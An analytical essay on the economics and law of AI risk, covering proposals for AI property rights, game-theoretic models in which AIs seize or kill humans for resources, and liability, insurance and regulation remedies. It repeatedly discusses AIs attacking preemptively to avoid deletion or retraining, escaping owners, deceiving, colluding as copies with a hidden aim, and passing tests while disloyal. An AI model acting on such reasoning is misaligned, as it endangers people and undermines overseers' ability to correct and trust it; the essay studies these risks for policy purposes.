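In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason not to seize other people's property even when it would be easy. Property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a civil war against them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody else's property would then seem safe. People everywhere would work and invest less, leaving less to buy, even for those who took the property.

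Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks AIs should be able to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose too. An AI that helped to rob humans would have to consider that it might be robbed next. This could protect humans even if they did no useful work.

The main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry and seized crops. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation doesn't explain all of these declines. Expropriating people who produce nothing might also do much less damage than taking from the people who grow the food and run the factories, as the Bolsheviks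 did.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, similarly objected that AIs could take everything from owners who do no useful work and leave the workers alone. Assadi answered that an AI that expects better models to replace it will one day have to live on its savings, so it won't want a rule that those who do no useful work lose their property. This argument holds only if AI keeps improving long after it has overtaken people, which Filan found plausible.

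The most capable AIs might never fear replacement, but Assadi thinks they would still have to consider how the AIs that work for them would react. Suppose people own $50 trillion, and the strongest AIs pay weaker ones $40 trillion a year. If robbing the humans frightened the weaker AIs into demanding 10% more, the strongest AIs would pay an extra $4 trillion a year, and after 12.5 years the robbery would have cost more than it brought in. If the weaker AIs demanded only 1% more, that would take 125 years. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which human conquerors can't do and which makes conquest more tempting. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first.

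Filan also asked why people kill pigs without worrying about the example this sets for AIs. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, and that pigs don't respect a rule against killing either. AIs, by contrast, would certainly know that better AIs were coming. But people have also started to think about how future AIs might treat them, and few have stopped eating pork as a result.

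### Turning a conflict into repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have rights, but for a different reason. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If it wants something its developer doesn't, the developer will want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will side with the developer. An AI that understands this has a reason to attack first, and people who understand that have a reason to attack even earlier.

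Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, and ask what would change if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue:

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without these rights | Payoffs with these rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
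| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per trade, so over 5,000 each after 1,667 trades |

Without these rights, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If one side stays peaceful, the other gets 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too instead of nothing. So both attack. The two sides can't solve this by signing a peace treaty, because if one broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce millions of small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end all future deals.

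A right not to be deleted would be less reliable, because it only transfers value from people to AIs. AIs that would get 1,000 from fighting need more than that to obey. People need more than 3,000, because otherwise they would do better to leave the AIs alone. The two sides together need more than 4,000, so no such transfer could satisfy both if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999.

Trade maintains peace less reliably than the table suggests. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace becomes the better choice. That is true only if the players are very patient. If a player values each trade 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000, and with any steeper discount, attacking a peaceful opponent is better from the start. With one trade a day, 0.06% is about 20% a year. An AI that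 expected its developer to replace it within a year or two could easily discount the future more than that.

Even with patient players, the game is a stag hunt, so either side might still attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights before they become dangerous would help show that people intend to trade.

People also need to have something to sell. They could sell land and minerals, but only until AIs had bought them all. After that, trade would depend on human labour, which could stay valuable even if AIs were better at every task. Suppose a repair would take an AI one hour, and the chip it runs on could earn $100 in that hour doing other work. A person needs five hours for the repair and charges $50 in total, so the AI saves $50 by hiring the person. A busy lawyer might hire an accountant for the same reason, even if the lawyer could do the accounts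 faster.

This works if AIs are short of something that people don't need, such as advanced chips. If they are short of energy, people's food and heating use up the resource the AIs most want. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AIs would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Trade might also stop because people had no use for what AIs offered. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy in which some agents are much more powerful than others. In equilibrium, the weaker agents don't use the stronger ones' products and gain nothing from them. In the game above, this lack of trade would remove the reason for peace.

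Gans is optimistic for a different reason. He considers a superintelligent AI that kills people because it fears they will shut it down. He points out that people aren't slowing AI down even now, because it is too valuable to them. They would have even less reason to threaten a more useful AI, so it wouldn't need to kill them in self-defence.

This is a good answer to one motive for killing people, but a particular system may not be valuable even if AI in general is. Developers often retire old models, and an old model with its own goals might not care that its successor was popular. An AI could also attack because it wanted people's land and power stations, even if it felt safe.

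### A trader who can kill the others

The economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that people had debated existential risk from AI for about 20 years without producing a formal model. One response was a model of "Walrasian existential risk", named after the economist Léon Walras. The model is a standard textbook economy with one change.

In the textbook version, several traders each start with a bundle of goods and exchange them at market prices. Nobody produces anything. Each trader wants more of every good and can spend only what their own bundle is worth. The new model makes the first trader an AI and gives it a choice, k, before trading starts. If k = 0, it trades like everyone else. If k = 1, it kills the other traders and takes their goods. Its budget is then

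(1 − k) × (value of its own goods) + k × (value of everyone's goods)

Suppose the AI starts with 60 computer chips and 50 doses of medicine, and people start with 40 chips. If the AI sells all the medicine, it might end up with 90 chips. If it kills everyone, it has all 100 chips and still has the medicine. The AI can always get at least as much by killing everyone as by trading, and it is indifferent between the two only if trade already brings it everything it wants.

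The result follows almost directly from the assumption that killing is free and always succeeds. It doesn't show whether a real AI could do it. But the model does show that the ordinary case for markets depends heavily on an unstated assumption that property rights hold. The proof of the first welfare theorem relies on traders being unable to afford any bundle they would prefer to their own. A trader who can choose k = 1 isn't limited to what they can afford, so the theorem no longer shows that everybody would stick to the outcome of trade.

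More realistically, an attempt to kill people might fail or destroy some of the goods, and anyone killed could no longer produce anything. The AI would then attack only if it valued what it expected to seize more than peaceful trade, including future trade.

### Taking, taxing and trading

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) works out when a powerful AI would prefer to leave people alive and productive. The AI in the model doesn't care about people but wants zinc, which they own and produce. If a government can punish theft and is better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If no government is strong enough to punish theft but people can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of the zinc so that they stay.

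People do worse under an AI with no rivals, though still not as badly as one might expect. If it takes everything this year, they have little reason to produce zinc next year. It may therefore prefer to tax them, as a dictator who expects to rule for decades might. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year from taxing. If δ is how much the AI values next year compared with this one, it taxes when

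δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what it gives up this year by taxing, and the left side depends on how far its takings would fall after a theft. In the following table, the numbers are invented, and the last row goes beyond Thompson's model, which assumes that people have to keep producing:

| What people contribute | Stealing, first year | Stealing, each later year | Taxing, each year | The AI taxes if next year counts for at least |
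| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuable work | 100 | 10 | 40 | 67% as much as this year |
| Work of little value | 100 | 1 | 5 | 96% as much |
| Nothing, but they own machines | 100 | 10 | 5 | It never taxes |

In the last row, the machines earn 10 a year whoever owns them. A 50% tax brings in 5 a year, while theft brings in all 10, plus the first year's haul. Hanson's retired owners are in this position. Thompson's argument is therefore much stronger for workers than for people who live on capital.

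The same goes for Thompson's bleakest case, in which the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Retired owners couldn't use this strategy, because they have no work to withhold.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that nobody can punish and that cares little about the future, and people who can't escape it. He expects AIs to be patient because they can live indefinitely as backups. He also warns that training them to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make theft more attractive. But an AI that expects a newer model to replace it has less reason to hold back than a dictator who expects to rule for a long time.

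People could also survive without keeping their property. An AI that taxes people as heavily as it likes has already taken over. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and finds that a patient AI would give its slaves food, education and health care if that made them more productive.

An earlier paper by Gans, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), starts from a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. Gans argues, in Thompson's summary, that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might still refrain from seizing resources, because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs and might lose control of them, the same problem people face with their own agents.

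### Copies with the same aims

That problem disappears if an AI can delegate to copies of itself that want exactly what it wants. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. This is a serious difficulty for Assadi's argument, since most AIs in use today are copies of a few models. A copy needn't fear losing its own property next if the other copies would use that property for the same purpose. People would also get little protection from turning to a rival AI if the rivals were all copies of the same one.

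Even AIs with different aims could agree to respect each other's property and take everyone else's. Human societies have done this for long periods. In the American South before the Civil War, planters' property was fairly secure and they kept investing, although enslaved people had no property rights at all. Expropriation threatens a property system when nobody knows who will be next, but a clear line between people with rights and people without them can make everyone who has rights feel safe.

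Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans. Bargains between perfectly rational parties can still fail if each has private information or can't commit to keeping its word. Some people expect AIs to solve these problems by showing each other their code, or by jointly building a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement. But neural networks are hard to interpret, and one party could hide a weakness in the bot. Coalitions that mix humans and AIs seem at least as natural to Assadi. In his view, denying AIs rights would itself give them a common cause, as it did for slaves who revolted.

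These are obstacles to a bargain between AIs that want different things, but copies with the same aims would have much less to bargain about.

Assadi's reading of history also suggests that a lot depends on how AIs arrive. When British settlers reached Tasmania, they shared no legal system with the people who lived there, and they took everything. Amazon is far more sophisticated than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize the ice cream, because it grew within a legal system they share. If AIs gradually join existing firms and courts, Assadi expects them to behave more like Amazon. The Cherokee are a harder case for this view. They had treaties with the federal government and had adopted the farming methods it recommended, but it still drove them off their land. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States too, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers. That may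 be true, but the risk of losing their trust didn't stop the government from removing the Cherokee.

A common reply to worries about disloyal AIs is that markets don't need loyal workers. Few people make cat food out of love for cats, but competition still gets cats fed. A cat food company that spent its money planning a coup would lose customers to companies that developed new flavours, and would then have to fight police who specialise in stopping coups. Companies staffed by selfish AIs would likewise face rival companies and AI-assisted governments.

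This argument is strong as long as the rivals and the police want something different from the plotters. A company can employ selfish people because their aims differ, so an accountant will report a thieving manager. If the manager, the accountant, the competitor and the police officer are all copies of one model with a hidden aim, none of them has a reason to report the others.

Owners could also lose their property legally. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts, which turned common land into private farms. Enclosure probably raised farm output, and living standards eventually rose for every class, but many villagers lost rights they had depended on for their living. AIs that could out-argue any lawyer and out-lobby any company might not need to break the law to take people's property.

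### What kind of failure it would be

Economists could reasonably describe a collapse of property rights as a market failure, a government failure, or the loss of the conditions a market needs. Which description they choose affects what Hanson can demand when he asks critics to name an externality.

Rasmusen's textbook chapter treats insecure property as a market failure because theft is wasteful. Suppose AIs could seize everything people own but would destroy 5% of it. If people handed over 96% and kept 4%, both sides would be better off, but nobody could enforce this Coasean bargain. Once people had given up the resources they needed to resist, the AIs could come back for the rest. Thompson suggests that if an AI was not trying to take people's property but harmed them by accident, for instance through pollution, they could pay it to stop. This deal would also be unenforceable if the AI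 were strong enough to take the money and keep polluting.

If seizing everything used up no resources, as in the Walrasian model, there would be no waste and no mutually beneficial bargain to miss. The outcome would be Pareto efficient, like Hammond's dictatorship, if the AI's gains count. If only people count, the outcome is plainly inefficient, because every person has lost everything. Pareto efficiency is therefore not much help in deciding whether to worry about the death of all humans, since that outcome can meet the definition.

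Governments might lose the ability to protect property partly because of what private firms had built and sold. Hanson could still blame the government and say that the market had done nothing wrong, since protecting property is the government's job. But secure property is a public good, and a firm can profit from making everyone's property slightly less secure. Suppose a firm would earn $1 billion from a new AI system that adds 0.01% to the chance that courts and police lose control. If people own $500 trillion in total, the expected loss is $50 billion, not counting any deaths. A firm worth $1.5 trillion bears only $150 million of that, which is less than it would earn, so it goes ahead.

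That is an ordinary externality, and it occurs while markets and courts still work. Two of the main arguments for AI property rights include a similar externality. Salib and Goldstein observe that a developer benefits from shutting down a disobedient AI, but anyone who might take the developer's side shares the risk of retaliation. Assadi recalls that after Nat Turner's slave rebellion in Virginia, someone compared slavery to farming tigers, which might be profitable for the farmer but endangers the neighbours. A company that forces AIs to work likewise doesn't bear the whole risk of a revolt.

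The third description, the loss of the conditions for a market, fits best once property rights have collapsed. Nobody can then meet the demand to name an externality, because there are no owners to compensate and no court to order compensation. That inability doesn't support Hanson's position, but the models don't show how likely such a collapse is.

Hanson could also object that a coalition of AIs strong enough to ignore every court is really a single dominant system, so his critics are still describing a sudden takeover. Such a coalition would act like one system, but it wouldn't need a small team or a sudden breakthrough. It could form over decades from products that thousands of firms bought for ordinary commercial reasons, and each purchase would add slightly to a risk that fell mostly on other people.

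## Whether liability or regulation can correct the failure

Hanson's second premise is that liability and insurance cover the losses that fall on bystanders. If this is true, developers already pay for the risks they impose on bystanders, and much of the externality disappears without new policy. The premise is most plausible for small accidents with a clear cause. It fails for the largest accidents, because the damages would exceed everything the developer owns or nobody would survive to claim them.

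### What developers have to pay for now

Tort law lets people sue for harm suffered outside a contract, such as injuries from car crashes or medical malpractice. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable injury. No state court has clearly decided whether software counts as a product. If it does, some victims could win by showing that an AI was defective, without proving that anyone was careless.

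Several families have sued over suicides and other harms that they blame on chatbots, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five such cases. Other victims might not have a claim. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. American negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses, so the customer might be unable to recover the money from anyone.

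Some states have passed their own laws. California no longer lets defendants escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and both California and New York require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argued in late November that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity, if not a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

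The European Union is stricter about ordinary accidents. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software such as AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for them to prove one. But only individuals can claim compensation, and the directive provides no punitive damages. A producer can also usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, which may be easy for an AI system that even its makers don't understand well. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU also tries to prevent harm through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

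### Why damages miss the largest harms

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes three kinds of harm that ordinary damages can't deal with: human extinction, a disaster so disruptive that courts stop working, and harm too large for the developer and its insurers to pay for. Weil thinks insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each.

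The biggest companies could pay more than that from their own assets. But a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for at most 150,000 deaths, and any further deaths would cost its shareholders nothing. Suppose its new system has a 1% chance of killing a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. Removing this risk would be worth $100 billion to the potential victims but only $15 billion to the company, so the company would not take a precaution that cost $40 billion.

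Requiring insurance against extinction wouldn't help either. An insurer could charge almost nothing for a policy that promised trillions of dollars, because it would never have to pay if everyone were dead.

### Punishing accidents that resemble a catastrophe

In *Foom Liability* (2023), Hanson proposed a way around this problem, which is to make developers pay heavily for AI accidents that fall short of a sudden takeover. A takeover requires many things to go wrong at once, so he expects many accidents in which only some of them do. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape from its owner without being able to do much damage. Liability for these accidents would give developers a reason to prevent the conditions that could also lead to a catastrophe. Hanson offered the proposal as a compromise with people who worry more about AI than he does, because it should do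 a lot of good if the danger is large and cost little if it is small.

Hanson would set the damages by the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N

- D is the total that the developer owes.
- H is the harm that the victims suffered.
- M is a fixed amount, greater than zero, that applies however small the harm was.
- F is a multiplier greater than 1.
- N is the number of aggravating conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm.

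The eight conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had an owner who negligently failed to monitor it, had undergone a large change in its values, fought its owner for control of itself, and stole property from someone other than its owner.

Hanson leaves the values of M and F open. If M is $10 million, F is 3 and the victims lose $50 million, the developer owes:

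| Conditions that contributed (N) | Damages |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $60 million |
| 2 | $540 million |
| 4 | $4.86 billion |
| 6 | $43.7 billion |
| 8 | about $394 billion |

The fixed amount, M, matters when the harm happens to be small. Suppose an AI meets all eight conditions but steals only $10,000 worth of computing power before its owner shuts it down. The developer would owe about $66 billion, compared with about $66 million without M.

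Hanson would make this liability strict, meaning the developer pays even if it was careful. American courts already treat people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers this way, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. He would also require insurance where the harm could exceed what the responsible parties own. Much of the money would go to a broader group than the victims.

Some of Hanson's conditions now describe ordinary products, since almost every AI agent of 2026 acts as an agent and has a wide scope of tasks. If a coding agent deletes a stranger's files by mistake, a court might count both conditions and multiply the damages by nine, even though the accident had little in common with a takeover. The list would work better if it counted only the more alarming conditions, such as deception and resisting control.

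Weil would also combine strict liability with punitive damages, but would base the damages on the risk that the developer took. In one of Weil's examples, a system does limited harm, but by deploying it the developer ran a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of human extinction. If the million lives are worth $10 million each, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. If everyone's lives are worth $8 quadrillion, the second has an expected cost of $8 billion. The developer should therefore expect to pay $9 billion for the harms that nobody could sue over.

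How much a court should award depends on how likely a lesser accident was. If the chance of a successful lawsuit was 90%, an award of $10 billion gives the developer an expected cost of $9 billion. To keep the expected cost the same, the award has to be $90 billion if the chance was 10%, and $900 billion if it was 1%.

Weil's method ties the penalty to the danger, whereas Hanson's numbers are somewhat arbitrary. But Hanson's formula doesn't require a jury to estimate the chance of human extinction. Weil expects experts to disagree in court about how much worse an accident could have been, but doesn't think juries need to be precise. If their mistakes aren't biased in one direction, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount on average.

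American law would have to change for either proposal to work. Weil notes that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. At a ratio of nine to one, victims who lost $50 million could get at most $500 million in total, about a tenth of what Hanson's formula gives with four conditions.

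### Whether near misses would come first

Both proposals depend on lesser accidents happening before the catastrophe. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. But most of these may not give anyone grounds to sue. Hanson has clarified that a near miss counts only if it hurts someone whom the responsible party had a duty not to hurt. A developer that catches its AI plotting in a test owes nothing. That gives developers a good reason to test, but it also means that courts would never hear about many of the most informative cases.

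Someone who expects a sudden takeover might also doubt that the most dangerous AIs would cause near misses, because a system clever enough to take over would realize that an early attempt might fail, and wait. Yet Yudkowsky, who has long warned about sudden takeovers, wrote that he could see Hanson's scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. Less capable systems might still misbehave too early, which would give their developers a reason to fix problems that a later system might share.

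A larger worry is that developers would hide near misses. Higher damages give them more reason to prevent accidents, but also more reason to conceal the ones that happen. Courts can make up for undetected accidents by increasing the penalty for the rest. If they find out about only one in five, multiplying the damages by five restores the incentive to prevent accidents on average. Rewards for employees who report accidents would make concealment harder. However, Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that investigates its own risks produces evidence that victims could later use against it, so it may prefer not to investigate. Bigger penalties would make this problem worse.

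Proving what caused an accident may be difficult too. Under Hanson's formula with F at 3, each condition that a court counts triples the damages. A fifth condition would cost the developer another $9.7 billion in the example, so the two sides would spend a lot arguing about whether an AI's values had changed. Responsibility for harm that arises from many systems at once is even harder to assign. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers developers unlikely to be liable for many such harms unless the law changes significantly.

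Still, damages can deter a firm without equaling the whole expected harm. In the release example, the firm earns $50 billion by adding 0.1% to the risk of extinction, which costs the world $8 trillion, more than any firm could pay. But a firm worth $1.5 trillion would call off the release if it saw more than about a 3.3% chance of a lesser accident for which a court would take everything it had. A start-up worth $5 billion that could earn $1 billion from the same release would go ahead unless that chance was above 20%. Damages can therefore deter rich developers quite well if lesser accidents are reasonably likely to come first, but they do little if the first accident causes extinction.

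### Harms without credit for benefits

Strict liability can also deter too much. If the release adds only 0.01% to the risk of extinction, the expected loss is $800 billion and the benefit to the world is about $2.3 trillion, so the release is worth making. But a firm that earns $50 billion from it and has to pay $800 billion will cancel it, because the firm pays for all of the harm and gets about 2% of the benefit.

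This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence, under which a court can consider the benefits to other people. In the same example, $1 billion of extra testing would halve the risk. A court that understood this would hold the firm liable only if it skipped the testing, so the firm would do the testing and release the model.

That solution requires a court to know which precautions are reasonable. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, points out that judges and juries who aren't experts would set the standard only after people had been hurt, perhaps ten years after the developer's decision. Strict liability avoids this problem, because the developer has to work out which precautions are worth the cost. Weil sees a similar advantage in liability over detailed regulation, because the government doesn't have to specify how to make an AI safe, which even the leading developers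 don't yet know.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different kinds of harm. This seems sensible. Strict liability suits experiments that mainly benefit the developer and endanger strangers. Negligence is better for tools that hospitals or security teams use to protect people who never pay the developer.

### Insurance as a private regulator

Requiring insurance would mostly help with smaller developers. A start-up worth $5 billion might have an AI with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Without insurance, its owners expect to lose $50 million a year, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Precautions that cost $200 million a year and halve the risk would save them only $25 million. If the law requires $100 billion of cover, a fair premium is $1 billion a year, and the same precautions reduce it by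 $500 million. The start-up would therefore take them, provided the insurer can check that it has done so.

The blogger Peter McCluskey suggests requiring the most ambitious AI developers worldwide to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He worries more about a developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe than about one that knows its system might kill everyone. An insurer might estimate a 5% chance that the mistaken developer's AI would start a small war, and set the premium accordingly. Insurance would then partly correct the developer's misjudgment of the risk as well as the externality.

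McCluskey guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. Assuming an international agreement, he gives a 55% chance that the requirement would act as a leaky ban, which clever start-ups would avoid by designing AI that fell outside the legal definition. He gives a 10% chance to the outcome he hopes for, in which the requirement would delay AI for a year or two and encourage more safety research. He also warns that some countries might allow insurers that could never pay.

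Trout's study suggests that inability to pay isn't the main problem at the largest companies. It uses $20 billion as the upper limit of what commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could have paid such a claim themselves, though many start-ups couldn't have. Trout thought the claim might bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, unless its investors provided more money. A $20 billion claim would be just over 1% of Anthropic's November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion.

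This finding applies to accidents that insurers could cover, and $20 billion pays for only about 2,000 deaths. Because of the finding, Trout also looks for other reasons developers might take too little care. They race for customers, many have overconfident founders, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of the others. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if each of their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

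Suppose a $100 million safety research project would reduce the expected losses of each of four developers by $40 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all four would expect to save $160 million. The insurer could also require the same precautions from all of them, so none would fall behind by being careful.

Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents. Insurers counter this by charging riskier customers more, inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover some. Trout asks when these efforts do more good than moral hazard does harm. The answer depends on who sells the insurance. Insurers competing for customers may charge too little and settle for superficial safety checks.

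Trout therefore recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes, and a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it covers. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so this would be a big change. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would also enforce standards and whose members would review each other's accidents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company didn't fund the 2025 study.

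The proposal is strongest for disasters that cost billions of dollars but leave the insurer solvent. Trout acknowledges that nobody can insure commercially against extinction, but hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make it less likely. Premiums for rare catastrophes would depend heavily on guesswork. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could make insurance against injury much more expensive, harming the people it is supposed to protect.

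### Paying before the disaster

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay people in advance for the risk of killing them. He argues from property rights that someone who gambles with other people's lives, and couldn't compensate them after losing, is taking something from them even if the gamble succeeds. At $1 million per life, a release that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction would require a payment of $1,000 to everyone on Earth.

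A commenter on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* estimated that AI companies might owe about $100 billion a year in insurance premiums. The calculation uses skilled forecasters' 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, and assumes that the world is worth 20 times its annual output and that the companies pay in 77 yearly instalments. It leaves out the value of human lives.

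The same reader thought a company could exploit a loophole by promising humanity 91% of the universe instead of 90%, declaring that this was worth more than any premium, and changing nothing else. Others objected that nobody can measure the probability objectively, so officials could use such charges against almost any activity they disliked. A rich person might also refuse to accept a large risk of death for any sum, and a scheme that required everyone's consent would give that person a veto. Soares agreed that the idea was underspecified and said he wasn't proposing a particular policy.

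*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) uses a formal model to compare charging developers in advance with charging them afterwards. A developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology. A more ambitious AI is more useful, but its potential harm is more uncertain. The developer can set a price that captures all the benefit to users, but it suffers only as much of the external harm as one ordinary household does.

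Suppose each customer would pay $100 for the AI, and each customer's use costs a country's 100 million households an average of a thousandth of a cent each. The total harm is $1,000 per customer, but the developer weighs its $100 only against its own thousandth of a cent, so it releases the AI.

A tax equal to the harm that occurs would correct the market failure if the developer could always pay it. With limited liability, the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can lose. A tax on the expected harm avoids that problem because the developer pays before anything happens. But if the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk, the regulator has to know what the developer believes to set the right tax, and the developer has a reason to pretend to be more pessimistic than it is.

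Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the ideal taxes are too complicated to use. They recommend testing an AI on a small group first and letting a regulator decide whether to approve a wider release. The developer may still choose the wrong level of ambition, but society can use the AIs that turn out well and reject the others.

Approval has an advantage over a simple charge because the regulator can weigh all the benefits against all the harms. In the release example, the regulator would refuse a release with a 0.1% risk and allow one with a 0.01% risk. But the model assumes that a test on a few people does little harm and reveals something about what would happen if everyone used the technology. That is reasonable for a social media algorithm, but much less so for an AI that could escape during the test or that behaves well until it has more power.

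### Whether government would do better

Regulation can stop a disaster before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't require victims to identify who hurt them. It can also hold all developers in a country to the same rules, which reduces the pressure to race. Ramakrishnan, who generally favours negligence law, thinks that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce their risks. These checks would also help with evidence, since developers couldn't avoid knowing about a danger by refusing to look for it.

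One argument against regulation is that regulators lack the knowledge they need. Sharma (2025) argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that even at its best, government is too slow and knows too little to solve the problem alone, and that at its worst it gives in to the industry. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model in which more competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information. In that model, established firms, like the regulator, want only innovations that improve on the present situation, while newcomers push for approval whenever they would profit.

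However, a regulator that relies on established firms may end up protecting them from competition. Large developers can afford lawyers, tests and a $20 billion insurance policy, but start-ups usually can't. Keeping out a reckless start-up makes people safer, but keeping out one with a safer design deprives them of that design and of an independent competitor.

Rules can also delay AI that protects people. Suppose a new security model would prevent $8 billion in damage from cyberattacks each month and cause $1 billion in damage through misuse. Each month it waits for approval costs the public $7 billion. If delaying AI in general by a year costs $50 trillion, delaying it by a month is worthwhile only if that reduces the risk of extinction by at least about 0.05 percentage points. An approval process could easily achieve that by catching dangerous systems, but not by mostly checking paperwork.

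Poor regulation may be worse than none, according to an academic study reported in PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026). A weak rule could, for example, reassure customers and voters without restraining the most reckless developer. Courts aren't necessarily better. In *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, the think tank R Street sees the appeal of leaving AI to judges, but thinks the idea would be hard to dispute only if courts were expert and efficient and lawsuits were well founded.

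Several proposals would use expertise from outside government. Sharma would require the engineers who build commercial AI to hold licences, as doctors do, and let the profession set and enforce its own standards. An engineer who could lose a licence would have a personal reason to refuse a dangerous order. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety goals and licenses private regulators, and each developer has to hire one. Private regulators could adapt faster than a ministry, but they would have a reason to be lenient, because the developers would be their customers. The government would still need enough expertise to notice leniency and revoke licences.

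Myerson also thinks people could encourage higher safety standards without government regulation. Professional rules and a mutual insurer could do this to some extent, at least if most leading developers joined. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, objects that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. That is true if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, shared standards and reliable inspections could be enough.

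Myerson does see a role for government in a different problem. When a community loses many jobs at once, children may grow up without adults whose work they can imagine doing, and the damage can last for generations. He suggests that a tax on AI could subsidize human education, which such communities might need most. This tax might reduce an externality from job losses, but it wouldn't do much to make AI systems safer.

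### Which remedy fits which failure

No single policy corrects every failure:

| Failure | Remedy that fits best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents and misuse that hurt identifiable strangers | Ordinary damages, with required insurance for small developers | Victims with small losses rarely sue |
| A catastrophe that lesser accidents would probably precede | Extra damages for near misses | Developers may hide them |
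| A catastrophe without warning | Approval before release, or a charge in advance | Someone has to estimate a risk that nobody has observed |
| A race that developers would rather avoid | The same limits for all of them | Developers abroad may not comply |
| Safety research that helps rivals too | A mutual insurer or public funding | A mutual has little reason to study disasters beyond its policy limits |
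| Buyers who can't recognise a disloyal AI | Independent tests and published results | A disloyal AI may pass the tests |
| Layoffs that leave other firms with too few customers | A tax on each automated job | The effect may be too small to justify a tax |
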